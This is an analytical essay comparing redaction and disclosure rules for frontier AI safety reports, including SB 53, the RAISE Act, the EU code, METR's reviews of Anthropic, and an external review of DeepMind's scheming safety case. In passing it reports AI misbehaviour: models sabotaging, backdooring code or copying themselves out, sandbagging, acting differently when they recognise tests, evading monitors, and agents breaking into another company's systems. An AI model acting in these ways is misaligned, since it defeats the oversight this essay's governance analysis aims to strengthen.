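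A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the "character and justification" of what it removed, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the removed information for five years. If a developer blacks out a paragraph and adds "training method, trade secret", the reader learns the subject of the missing text and the reason for the cut, but the developer doesn't have to say whether its conclusions depend on that paragraph.

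A company could probably fit many test results into California's definition of a trade secret, even though this ground for redaction looks narrower than the EU's protection of "commercial interests". Under California law, a trade secret can be any information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret.

Nobody outside the company routinely sees the unredacted text. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, and he would probably need a reason to suspect an improper redaction before asking to see the redacted text. Developers also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the act exempts these from public records requests.

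The act's largest gap is that a developer can leave an awkward result out of a summary without marking the omission. The transparency report needs to include only summaries of the risk assessments, and a developer has to explain a cut only if it deletes something from a document it publishes. The main protection against such omissions is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

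### New York and the EU

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division read a developer's full safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators to replace most of the text with language modelled on California's, including nearly the same redaction rule. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, so some officials will have the job of reading what companies publish. Members of the public can't sue under either state's law.

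The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories write a framework and, for each of their most capable models, a model report. The model report is close to a safety case, since it includes their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The European Commission's AI Office gets the framework unredacted. It also gets the model report by the time the model goes on the market, redacted only where national security law requires it.

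The public gets only summarised versions, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. Companies may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safety or security measures. The code doesn't require them to mark what they removed. AI Office staff can compare the summary with the full version and object if it is misleading, but readers who see only the summary can't identify specific omissions to challenge.

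She may have another route, because Regulation 1049/2001 also applies to the AI Office's files. She could ask the Commission for a model report, as Prescrire asks EMA for a trial report, but she would probably have a harder time getting it. The General Court upheld EMA's decision to release the Translarna report partly because EU drug law doesn't restrict access to the file. The AI Act, by contrast, requires officials to respect the confidentiality of what companies send them, so the Commission would have a better argument than PTC had for presuming that the whole report is confidential.

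| Rule | What the developer publishes | Who sees the full text | Who can challenge a redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A framework, and a report on each new model with summaries of risk assessments | The developer, unless the state investigates | The attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar documents | The developer, unless the state demands it | The attorney general |
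| EU code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary | The AI Office | The AI Office, and perhaps someone who makes an access request |
| Anthropic's own policy | Regular risk reports, with redactions | Reviewers that Anthropic chooses, such as METR | Reviewers can object publicly but can't overrule the company |

### Anthropic's voluntary reports

The policy in the last row is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company writes and can change. Since February 2026, the policy has committed Anthropic to publishing a risk report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, to showing outside reviewers a version with few or no redactions.

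The reports contain a lot that Anthropic could have withheld. In the report published on 14 August 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an internal model that it doesn't plan to release. The most serious disclosure, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, was the gap in safeguards described in that headline, which lasted about eleven months.

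A company that wanted only to look good would have left that out. But in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's candour while pointing out that his favourable view assumed the company wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". He couldn't check that assumption from the public text, and few people outside the company could.

### METR's verdict on five redactions

One earlier report assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The company considered eight ways the model might, on its own initiative, contribute to a later catastrophe, such as by hiding back doors in code, corrupting the training data of future models or copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

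Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages it had cut from the public version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged these cuts by the same four criteria that METR had used in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

| Criterion | What METR found |
|---|---|
| Scope: what kind of text did Anthropic remove? | Five passages, each marked with a footnote. Most of the missing text was intellectual property |
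| Justification: were the stated reasons right? | Broadly. One of four passages labelled as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. A fifth, removed for "public safety", also protected Anthropic's operational security |
| Balance: did the company's interest in secrecy outweigh the public's in openness? | Yes, for all five, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage at little cost |
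| Materiality: did the missing text matter to METR's disagreements with the report? | It had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

The last criterion is the most useful because it gives readers information that neither a blacked-out passage nor a footnote under SB 53 would. METR's balancing test resembles the NRC's, but when the test favors disclosure, the NRC can publish the passage itself, while METR can only write that the company should have published it.

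METR endorsed almost everything Anthropic had done, while EMA reported rejecting about three-quarters of the commercial redactions that drug companies proposed in the first year of Policy 0070. With only five passages, the contrast is hard to interpret. Anthropic may have asked for less than drug companies do. METR may also be more lenient because it depends on the company for access, though it did criticise the report's reasoning. It thought the model might have behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests, and that Anthropic had relied too much on a small staff survey to show the limits of what the model could do.

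### What the black bars didn't cover

METR also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the sabotage report. Some of the answers changed METR's assessment, apparently more than the redacted passages did, and none of them appeared in the public report.

One concerned the tasks on which Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic had checked with an automated scan whether these tasks rewarded a model for seeking power. METR at first considered the public account of this scan a significant weakness. Anthropic then privately gave METR more results and explained that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, which people had checked instead. METR downgraded the problem to a minor one.

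Anthropic's report described the model as much better than its predecessors at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when told to try. In another answer to METR, Anthropic later said that these experiments had flaws and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the result but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected mistakes in the other experiments. People who read only the public report would have had no reason to change their views in either way.

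METR made clear that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave out each of these facts. Its four criteria apply to deleted text, and Anthropic had never put these facts in the report.

According to METR, Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research had no specific redactions for reviewers to comment on. But the report relied heavily on evidence that the public couldn't see, and it only summarized the results. This evidence included internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff about their use of the model.

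METR (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. The report also didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Yet it had fewer redactions than the sabotage report, so it would have seemed more open if judged by redactions alone.

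### How a true sentence can mislead

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much can depend on a few words. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

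METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. A year's work takes about 185 days at that speed, compared with about 182 days at a factor of two. The public wording, "Not yet by a factor of 2", is also true of a speed-up of 1.3, at which the same work would take about 281 days. A reader could reasonably have imagined a speed-up closer to 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

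The public wording isn't false, and Anthropic could defend it by saying that it thought its own estimate was too high. But the wording leaves out how close the estimate was to the line and the company's doubt about which side it was on. The sentence has no bracket or footnote indicating that a less certain version exists. It would also probably be hard to challenge under SB 53, since the company could show that it matched the central estimate.

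The difference mattered because in the same part of the report Anthropic discussed whether it had reached an early warning threshold in its safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic didn't quite concede METR's point, because it based the announcement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

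EMA's overview of Tecentriq was also accurate but easy to misread, though anyone could compare it with the assessment report. METR could compare Anthropic's two versions only because Anthropic had let it read both.

### One statement for four companies

METR tried a shorter redaction statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. The report was a pilot study of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. METR stated that, except where noted, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

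Because of that sentence, a reader who finds no note beside a conclusion knows that METR didn't need the hidden text to reach it. She still has to trust METR's view of what was important, and a different expert might have found a use for something METR considered minor.

But METR also let companies leave the exercise without any public notice. It may have had to offer this to get companies to join a voluntary pilot, since some might have stayed out for fear of being named if they left. As a result, readers can't tell from the list of four how many companies began, and a company with worrying results would have had the strongest reason to leave. EMA, by contrast, makes it public when a drug company withdraws an application.

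### The November assessment

METR's next study examined a single company, Anthropic, in much more depth. METR staff spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how far AI was accelerating research there. They interviewed Anthropic employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and data on how the company trains its models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though with substantial uncertainty.

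Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's safety report that wasn't already public. It received the full text on 22 October, two weeks before publication, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). A drug company also gets about two weeks to propose redactions to an assessment report, but EMA can refuse them.

METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted its report and to state whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It did both at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other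 AI developers".

METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe without giving away what they concealed. The NRC cited the same problem in 2001 when it refused to list even the types of document it had removed. METR still covered every redaction important to its conclusions, either in the table or in a note in the text.

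An outsider can use this to work out which parts of the argument she can test. She can partly check the acceleration so far, because the public report includes estimates based on the models' test scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and, in his view, made that argument untenable.

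A reader can do much less with the forecast. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, which may be its most alarming conclusion. According to Faisal, the redacted material includes detailed analyses of the constraints on development, indicators of progress in algorithms, and projections of future models' results. An economist who suspects that a shortage of computing power will slow progress can't find out why METR disagreed.

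Her reading could have been valuable because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. One honest reader might have been enough for a single clear measurement, but other experts could reach a different conclusion from the same data when the evidence is this ambiguous.

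According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. That they concluded there was some anyway is some evidence that the missing material was persuasive, though their judgment is no substitute for reading the material.

### What evaluators may publish

METR's right to publish depends on its agreement with Anthropic, since neither state law gives evaluators that right. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

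Anthropic may well have limited each redaction in the November assessment to what it considered sensitive. But when a study is about how a company does its research, the sensitive details are likely to be the informative ones, so even "narrow" redactions may remove much of what is informative.

OpenAI announced similar arrangements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work inside the company on an agreed subject. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

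| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | METR, with six staff given employee-like access | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Who publishes | METR, with no company veto | Each assessor, independently |
| What the company may remove | Any non-public information in the November assessment; narrow redactions under the terms announced in October | Confidential information |
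| Delay | Anthropic had the November text for two weeks | OpenAI can request one |

OpenAI's four assessors are less likely to all miss the same problem than a smaller group would be, and the company would find it harder to quietly drop one of them over an unwelcome report. But each assessor works within an agreed scope and may have no right to pursue a problem it notices outside that scope.

If a report concerns a model that the company is about to release, a request to delay publication could matter more than a redaction, because outsiders would read the criticism after the public had started using the model, as they do with an approval package. A short delay is easy to justify if an assessor has found a security flaw that the company needs to repair.

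In these agreements, the two disclosure rights that METR used in November matter more to readers than the right to publish. Without them, METR could have published the same conclusions with the same public evidence, and readers would have thought that evidence was complete.

### Parliament asks for the full report

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland. Faisal reports that Byrne asked for the unredacted METR assessment, or some other access to the missing material, and for the basis of each redaction. An answer to the last request would have given MPs something like a Vaughn index. Byrne's committee was already holding an inquiry into AI and had questioned senior staff from Anthropic and three other developers in October.

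Anthropic refused on 4 December. In her reply, White (2026) said the redactions had removed information that was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers, but she didn't discuss them individually. She wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered them serious, and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". She called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

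Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this didn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

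Anthropic's reason is unusual because it could be both commercial and public-spirited. A drug company that keeps a recipe from its rivals mainly protects itself. If faster AI development is dangerous, as Anthropic's leaders have argued, keeping research methods from competitors might protect everyone. But a company interested only in its market share would redact the same passages, so outsiders can't tell the company's motive from the redactions.

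Either way, Byrne has the stronger argument on confidential access. Anthropic is worried about rival developers, and his committee isn't one. Anthropic could reply that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, or that MPs could reveal the material in a debate, where parliamentary privilege would protect them from being sued. Those would be reasonable concerns, but White didn't raise them in her letter.

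She did point out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for companies to "pace the frontier" and for legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves. Legislators would find it difficult to set such a limit without knowing how fast the systems are improving now and what might slow them down, and Anthropic's redactions largely concern what might slow them down.

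Commons committees can order people to produce papers, but they have few practical ways to punish a refusal, especially by a foreign company. The US Congress has more power over Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that it subpoena the company. If Anthropic instead agrees to Byrne's second request, MPs could check whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions. They would probably need expert help, and like a researcher who signs a confidentiality agreement with Health Canada, they couldn't show anyone else what they found.

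## Which redaction rules and formats would let outsiders test an AI deployment argument?

Even if Byrne's committee gets the text that Anthropic removed, everyone else will have to work from what developers publish. A team of six tested how much a reviewer can assess that way by examining a safety case for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using little besides public documents. They were able to find serious weaknesses largely because the company had set out its reasoning step by step. They also had to fill in basic facts that the company hadn't published, few of which look like secrets.

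### What six reviewers found in a published safety case

In the safety case, published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. It reasoned that to do so, a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human and some situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and where it is operating). The company's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short.

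*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports that each member of the review team spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or four person-months in total. The team knew about safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, though some members had never worked on a safety case. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on the team's draft.

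Each member first read the document alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody would adopt a colleague's view. The team then checked whether each step followed from the last, weighed the evidence and drew up its own list of ways the model might cause harm. Finally, it wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case was inadequate. The team had already found many of its main concerns in the first reading, so a few experienced people could probably learn a lot in days.

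The reviewers' most damaging objection was to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. Google DeepMind had supported this claim by saying that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers cited two accidents in response. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both mistakes passed through ordinary controls without anyone hiding them, though only the CrowdStrike outage exceeded the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

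The reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the underlying abilities in real use. Google DeepMind also hadn't ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. In the company's own experiments, current models had swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

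None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers set out to prove the system unsafe, and they held the document to the standard for a release decision, though it may have been only a research exercise. But their objection about stealth didn't depend on hidden data. If a developer publishes the premises of its safety case, a reader can sometimes refute one by citing a well-known accident, whereas a statistician who doubts a drug trial usually needs the company's numbers.

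### What the public version must keep

The gaps that slowed the reviewers make a good list of what a developer shouldn't be able to leave out.

| What to keep | What Google DeepMind's readers lacked | What a developer might still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the company had used the argument to decide on deployment | Nothing |
| Definition of harm | Any threshold for "severe". The reviewers chose $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident | Nothing |
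| Description of the system | Whether the claim covered the model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards | How sensitive monitors work |
| Deployment setting | Whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees | Network layouts and security settings |
| Hazard analysis | A systematic list of ways the system could cause harm, with estimates of risk | Steps that would help an attacker |
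| Expiry | What change in the model or its use would make the argument invalid | Nothing |

Barrett and colleagues would also have the developer explain how it chose its pass marks, which parts of the argument it considers weakest, and what evidence would overturn the conclusion. They accept that some test materials may have to stay private, but in that case they want the developer to say that the evidence exists and explain its role in the argument.

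Redaction rules alone wouldn't have filled the gaps in the table. Google DeepMind's document never included a definition of severe harm, and the public text on Anthropic's sabotage report never included the company's answers to METR's questions. Neither was redacted, so a rule about required contents has to come before any rule about redaction.

### Where the drug and nuclear comparisons break down

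Navaie's (2026) *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* points out that drug companies keep synthesis routes secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects. A developer could likewise keep its training methods secret and publish how it tested the model. Nuclear regulation offers a precedent for handling details that would help both critics and attackers.

But drug and nuclear regulators write their own assessments, so Britain's nuclear inspectors could tell readers about the problem with Holtec's lake without publishing Holtec's calculations. When an AI developer redacts a page, there may be no other account of what was on it.

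Drug and nuclear regulators can also refuse approval. The online essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects that AI evaluators let companies continue until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous, which reverses the burden of proof. A reader replied that American drug makers once didn't bear that burden either, and that the FDA gained the power to demand proof of both safety and efficacy only in 1962. That history is a reason to be patient about regulation, but for now an outsider who refutes a safety case can't make anyone withdraw the model.

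Unlike a pill, an AI system can also change after approval. The reviewers of the Gemini safety case published their findings nearly a year after it appeared, a long time for a frontier model. A safety case may rely on a model lacking planning and situational awareness, abilities that developers are trying to improve. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case allowed for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, as well as some further training. Once the model exceeded that margin, the developer would have to write a new case.

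Publishing the questions from an AI test can spoil the test, because later models may learn the answers in training, whereas publishing a drug trial's result doesn't make the result less true. Some test questions could also help a person who wants to do harm. An AI model, unlike a drug, can behave better because it has noticed that it is being tested.

Finally, nobody has agreed on how to measure harm from AI. The FDA's reviewers could judge an antidepressant by an outcome fixed in advance, and American reactor designers have a 2,200°F limit on fuel cladding temperature. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and outsiders can't show that a model exceeds a limit its developer hasn't set.

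### Seven rules and their weak points

**Proof of harm for each passage.** European courts expect a company to explain how releasing a specific passage would harm it. For AI, the explanation may itself be hazardous, and there may be no regulator to receive it. Navaie proposes a committee that would complete a form for each restriction, covering who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether a partial cut would be enough, what level of access to allow, and when to reconsider. The public would see only the type of material, the access level, the review date and the members' signatures. Anyone could appeal to a second committee, and at least half of its members would be new. This would keep the hazardous explanation from the public, but developers would have to agree to obey the committee.

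The American nuclear system requires two versions of a document, one complete and one redacted, and a sworn reason for the redactions. This shows readers where the gaps are and makes a named manager answerable for them. However, a manager could truthfully swear that a number is commercially valuable even if the whole argument depends on it. The rule is still worth having because a developer that already prepares a redacted report would have little extra to write.

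One format is a fixed template, such as the 28-item checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) for reporting tests that check AI models for dangerous knowledge of chemical or biological weapons. Its items include the number of test questions, how human experts scored, and whether safeguards were active. If an answer is too sensitive to publish, the developer shows it to an independent body and publishes that body's statement. The checklist covers only the quality of reporting, and its designers acknowledge that a company could complete every item and still run a bad test.

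Better reporting can change how readers interpret a result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares reports on three models against the checklist. OpenAI's report showed its o3 model scoring 59% on a virology test, the same as the older o1, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier version with one correct answer per question. When the test's creators ran a harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The creators published their recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out, so the company couldn't have followed it, but a line about the easier version's limits would have warned readers.

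None of the three reports included a sample question from these tests or stated concretely what would prove its conclusions wrong. Reed and colleagues argue that a developer could publish one question, with dangerous details removed, without spoiling a private test.

An evaluator could state whether a report's conclusions depend on the redacted text. Statements like METR's rest on one evaluator's view of what matters. Making a separate statement for each main conclusion could reduce this problem, because readers would know which ones to treat with caution.

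A developer could disclose now that a restricted document exists and publish the text once the danger has passed. By then the public may have been using the model for a year, and the company may have lost interest in keeping its promise. A fixed release date would help hold the company to it. Researchers could still use the old evidence to check whether a reviewer's past reassurances had been justified, much as Turner and colleagues used old FDA files to check medical journals.

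**Giving a trusted reviewer full access** protects secrets best, but the public has to rely on that reviewer's judgment. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a useful addition for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. If the evidence were too dangerous to publish, a confidential panel would examine it. If even the panel couldn't see it, the researchers could make only a weaker claim. A similar rule for AI developers would give them a reason to disclose more, because withholding evidence from the panel would limit how strong a claim they could make.

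**Publication of dissent and refusals.** Staff might stop writing down their doubts if they expected to read them in the news, a worry that also applies to the FDA's reviewers. A developer could publish the substance of a disagreement without names, and reporting notable disagreements about what the results mean is already part of STREAM. Refusals are harder to publish because a company that shelves a model has no public application to withdraw. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses a partial solution for outside reviews, in which a developer could block the findings but the public would still learn who did the review, when and for what purpose. EMA handles withdrawn drug applications similarly, but it usually publishes some of the substance too.

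### Published evidence or trusted reviewers?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early to rely on verdicts. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that the science of losing control of AI is so immature that companies' claims are often too vague to verify. She wants outside investigators to produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but not that they had answered difficult scientific questions correctly.

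She gives three reasons. Companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry have less to gain from rapid progress and might choose a more cautious standard. And published evidence lets people judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

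The case for confidential review is that some of the most important facts can't be published. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that independent auditors get deep access to a company's systems, records and staff. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, and the public would get a summarised or redacted version. The lowest of the proposal's four levels of assurance matches the best current practice. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, though nobody yet knows how to do this. The report would expire automatically when its assumptions stopped holding, since an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

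Several of the many people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that could do these audits, so they have a conflict of interest. But a review at Anthropic in March 2026 supports the proposal. A METR employee spent three weeks there attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Readers of a public report could not have done this, and publishing enough detail for them to try would also have helped attackers.

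*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers embarrassed by poor internal processes will cooperate more if reviewers agree to keep their findings private. That may well be true, but confidentiality protects the companies the public most needs to know about.

Secrets can also leak from a trusted reviewer. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second, attackers probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues propose that reviewers work in the developer's offices, with limits on what they can take away. This reduces the risk of a leak but makes reviewers more dependent on the company, so the proposal would also rotate them and restrict when they can take a job there.

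Cotra's position and that of Brundage and colleagues are closer than they sound. Cotra accepts redactions, and she notes that METR didn't publish its prompts or code when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Brundage and colleagues want readers to see the auditors' reasoning. Cotra has the better argument about what to publish when the evidence could be read in several ways. The Gemini reviewers could attack a premise only because they could read it. This applies less to live security systems, because a reviewer has to test them and most readers would gain little from a description.

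Research that could speed up rivals is the hardest case for Cotra. Publishing how a company monitors its agents could make the whole industry safer, while publishing how it trains them faster might not. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, discusses a plan that would avoid this problem by having the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI, let each other see all AI research, and agree on what to ban. Without such a deal, a developer can still reasonably withhold methods that would mainly help a competitor go faster.

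### One argument under three rules

Suppose a developer wants to show that its new model gives beginners no substantial help with a dangerous laboratory task. Its argument has five steps:

1. Beginners usually fail at one difficult stage, and they can't cause harm without completing it.
2. A harmless exercise is a fair substitute for that stage.
3. In a trial of 60 volunteers, the model raised the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, the developer's definition of substantial help.
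4. The testers switched off the safety filters and got the best out of the model.
5. The conclusion holds for six months, unless the developer trains the model further.

The first version of the report removes the name of the stage, the exercise, the trial's results and the testers' methods, marking each cut with brackets and giving a sworn reason for it. The second follows a template like STREAM, which covers question-and-answer tests and so would need to be adapted for trials with people. In the third, a trusted reviewer reads everything and publishes a one-page verdict, which states that nothing in the withheld text undermines it.

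The table shows whether an outsider could challenge each step.

| Step | Two versions with sworn reasons | Fixed template | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One stage is essential | Partly: she can ask why the developer considered only one | Partly: the same | Only if the reviewer describes it |
| 2. The exercise is a fair substitute | No | Partly: from a censored example | No |
| 3. The model gave little help | No, but she can contest the cut | Yes | No |
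| 4. The testers tried hard enough | Partly: she knows the filters were off | Partly: she also gets an outline of the methods | No, but the reviewer can repeat the test |
| 5. The result holds for six months | Yes | Only if the template asks, which STREAM doesn't | Only if the reviewer mentions it |

The third step shows what the template adds. It makes the developer report that 6 of the 30 volunteers with the model succeeded (20%), compared with 4 of the 30 without it (13%). The difference is about 7 points, comfortably below 20. But the usual formula for the margin of error gives

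1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80/30 + 0.13 × 0.87/30) ≈ 0.19

or 19 points in either direction. The model's true effect could therefore be anything from a 12-point drop to a 25-point rise, and the trial can't rule out substantial help. Doubling the number of volunteers, with the same success rates, would only just bring the upper end below 20.

None of those four numbers would help anyone carry out the task. In the bracketed version, the developer could withhold them by swearing that they would show rivals how capable its model was. The trusted reviewer might do the same calculation and object, or might accept the 7 points. Readers of the one-page verdict might not be able to tell which had happened.
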